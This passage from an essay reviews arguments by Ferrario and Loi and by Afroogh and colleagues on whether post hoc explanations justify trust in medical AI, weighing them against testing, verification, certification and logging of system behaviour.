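Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations justify a doctor's trust in a medical AI system. Tests can show how reliable the system is without any explanation. Reading an explanation to decide whether an output is correct is a form of monitoring, so a doctor who does this regularly monitors the system more, not less. Explanations may help developers repair a system before doctors use it, but Ferrario and Loi argue that it is then the repaired system's performance in tests that justifies the doctor's trust.

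They find explanations more promising when a patient has to decide whether to trust the doctor and the system as a pair. Suppose a dermatologist and an AI system disagree about whether a patient has skin cancer. The system is more accurate on average, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. A heat map then shows that the system relied on pixels far from the skin lesion, so the dermatologist ignores its output. If explanations often help doctors catch errors in this way, the pair becomes more reliable and patients can trust its use of AI with less checking, partly because their doctors do not trust the system completely.

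Ferrario and Loi acknowledge that experiments are needed to show whether explanations have this effect in practice. They suggest that explainability can serve as a rough sign of a pair's reliability while direct evidence is scarce. That seems too generous, because several of the experiments on overreliance found that explanations led people to accept more wrong outputs. A hospital would do better to measure how often doctors using the system reach the right diagnosis with and without explanations. If the explanations help, it could then test whether doctors can safely review fewer cases.

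### The case for moving beyond explainable AI

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in their position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They argue that the field should stop using post hoc explanations to win end users' trust and concentrate on verifying and certifying what systems do. Like London, they draw a parallel with medicine. People have safely used the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades, although researchers still do not completely understand how it works. Patients rely on doctors and pharmacists who know the evidence, and Afroogh and colleagues want users to rely similarly on AI outputs that experts have verified.

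As part of their case, they cite a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased AI system lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even though it came with explanations, which did not help them recognise the bias. The explanations therefore failed as a safeguard, but the study does not show that they lowered accuracy further, because the biased advice alone could have caused the loss.

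Afroogh and colleagues also make a logical argument about explanations that use a second model to imitate the first. Like Rudin, they point out that a perfect imitation would make it pointless to have two models. If the imitation is imperfect, they argue, someone has to explain how the two models are related, which requires a third model, and so on without end. They call this a paradox, but an imperfect imitation does not require a third model, because people can measure how well it predicts the original model's behaviour without one. The argument also does not apply to counterfactual explanations, which involve no second model.

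Their practical proposals include standard tests for each field, panels of experts, records of how accurate predictions were, and certificates that state the conditions under which a system performed well. For systems in which several AI agents use one another and outside tools, they recommend tamper-resistant logs and rules that the software enforces while it runs. A good log records the system's actions, many of which a post hoc explanation may leave out.

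These proposals would make many systems safer to use, but they don't remove the burden of testing. Experts who verify outputs one at a time need to check as many as any other tester would. They can also all miss the same problem, as a panel of cost analysts might have done with the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

Afroogh and colleagues want developers to keep using interpretability methods to find mistakes, detect harmful content and change how models behave, provided nobody presents the results as explanations of the world. They mainly criticize the explanations that companies show to doctors, customers or regulators to persuade them to trust an opaque system, and they exempt inherently interpretable models from this criticism.
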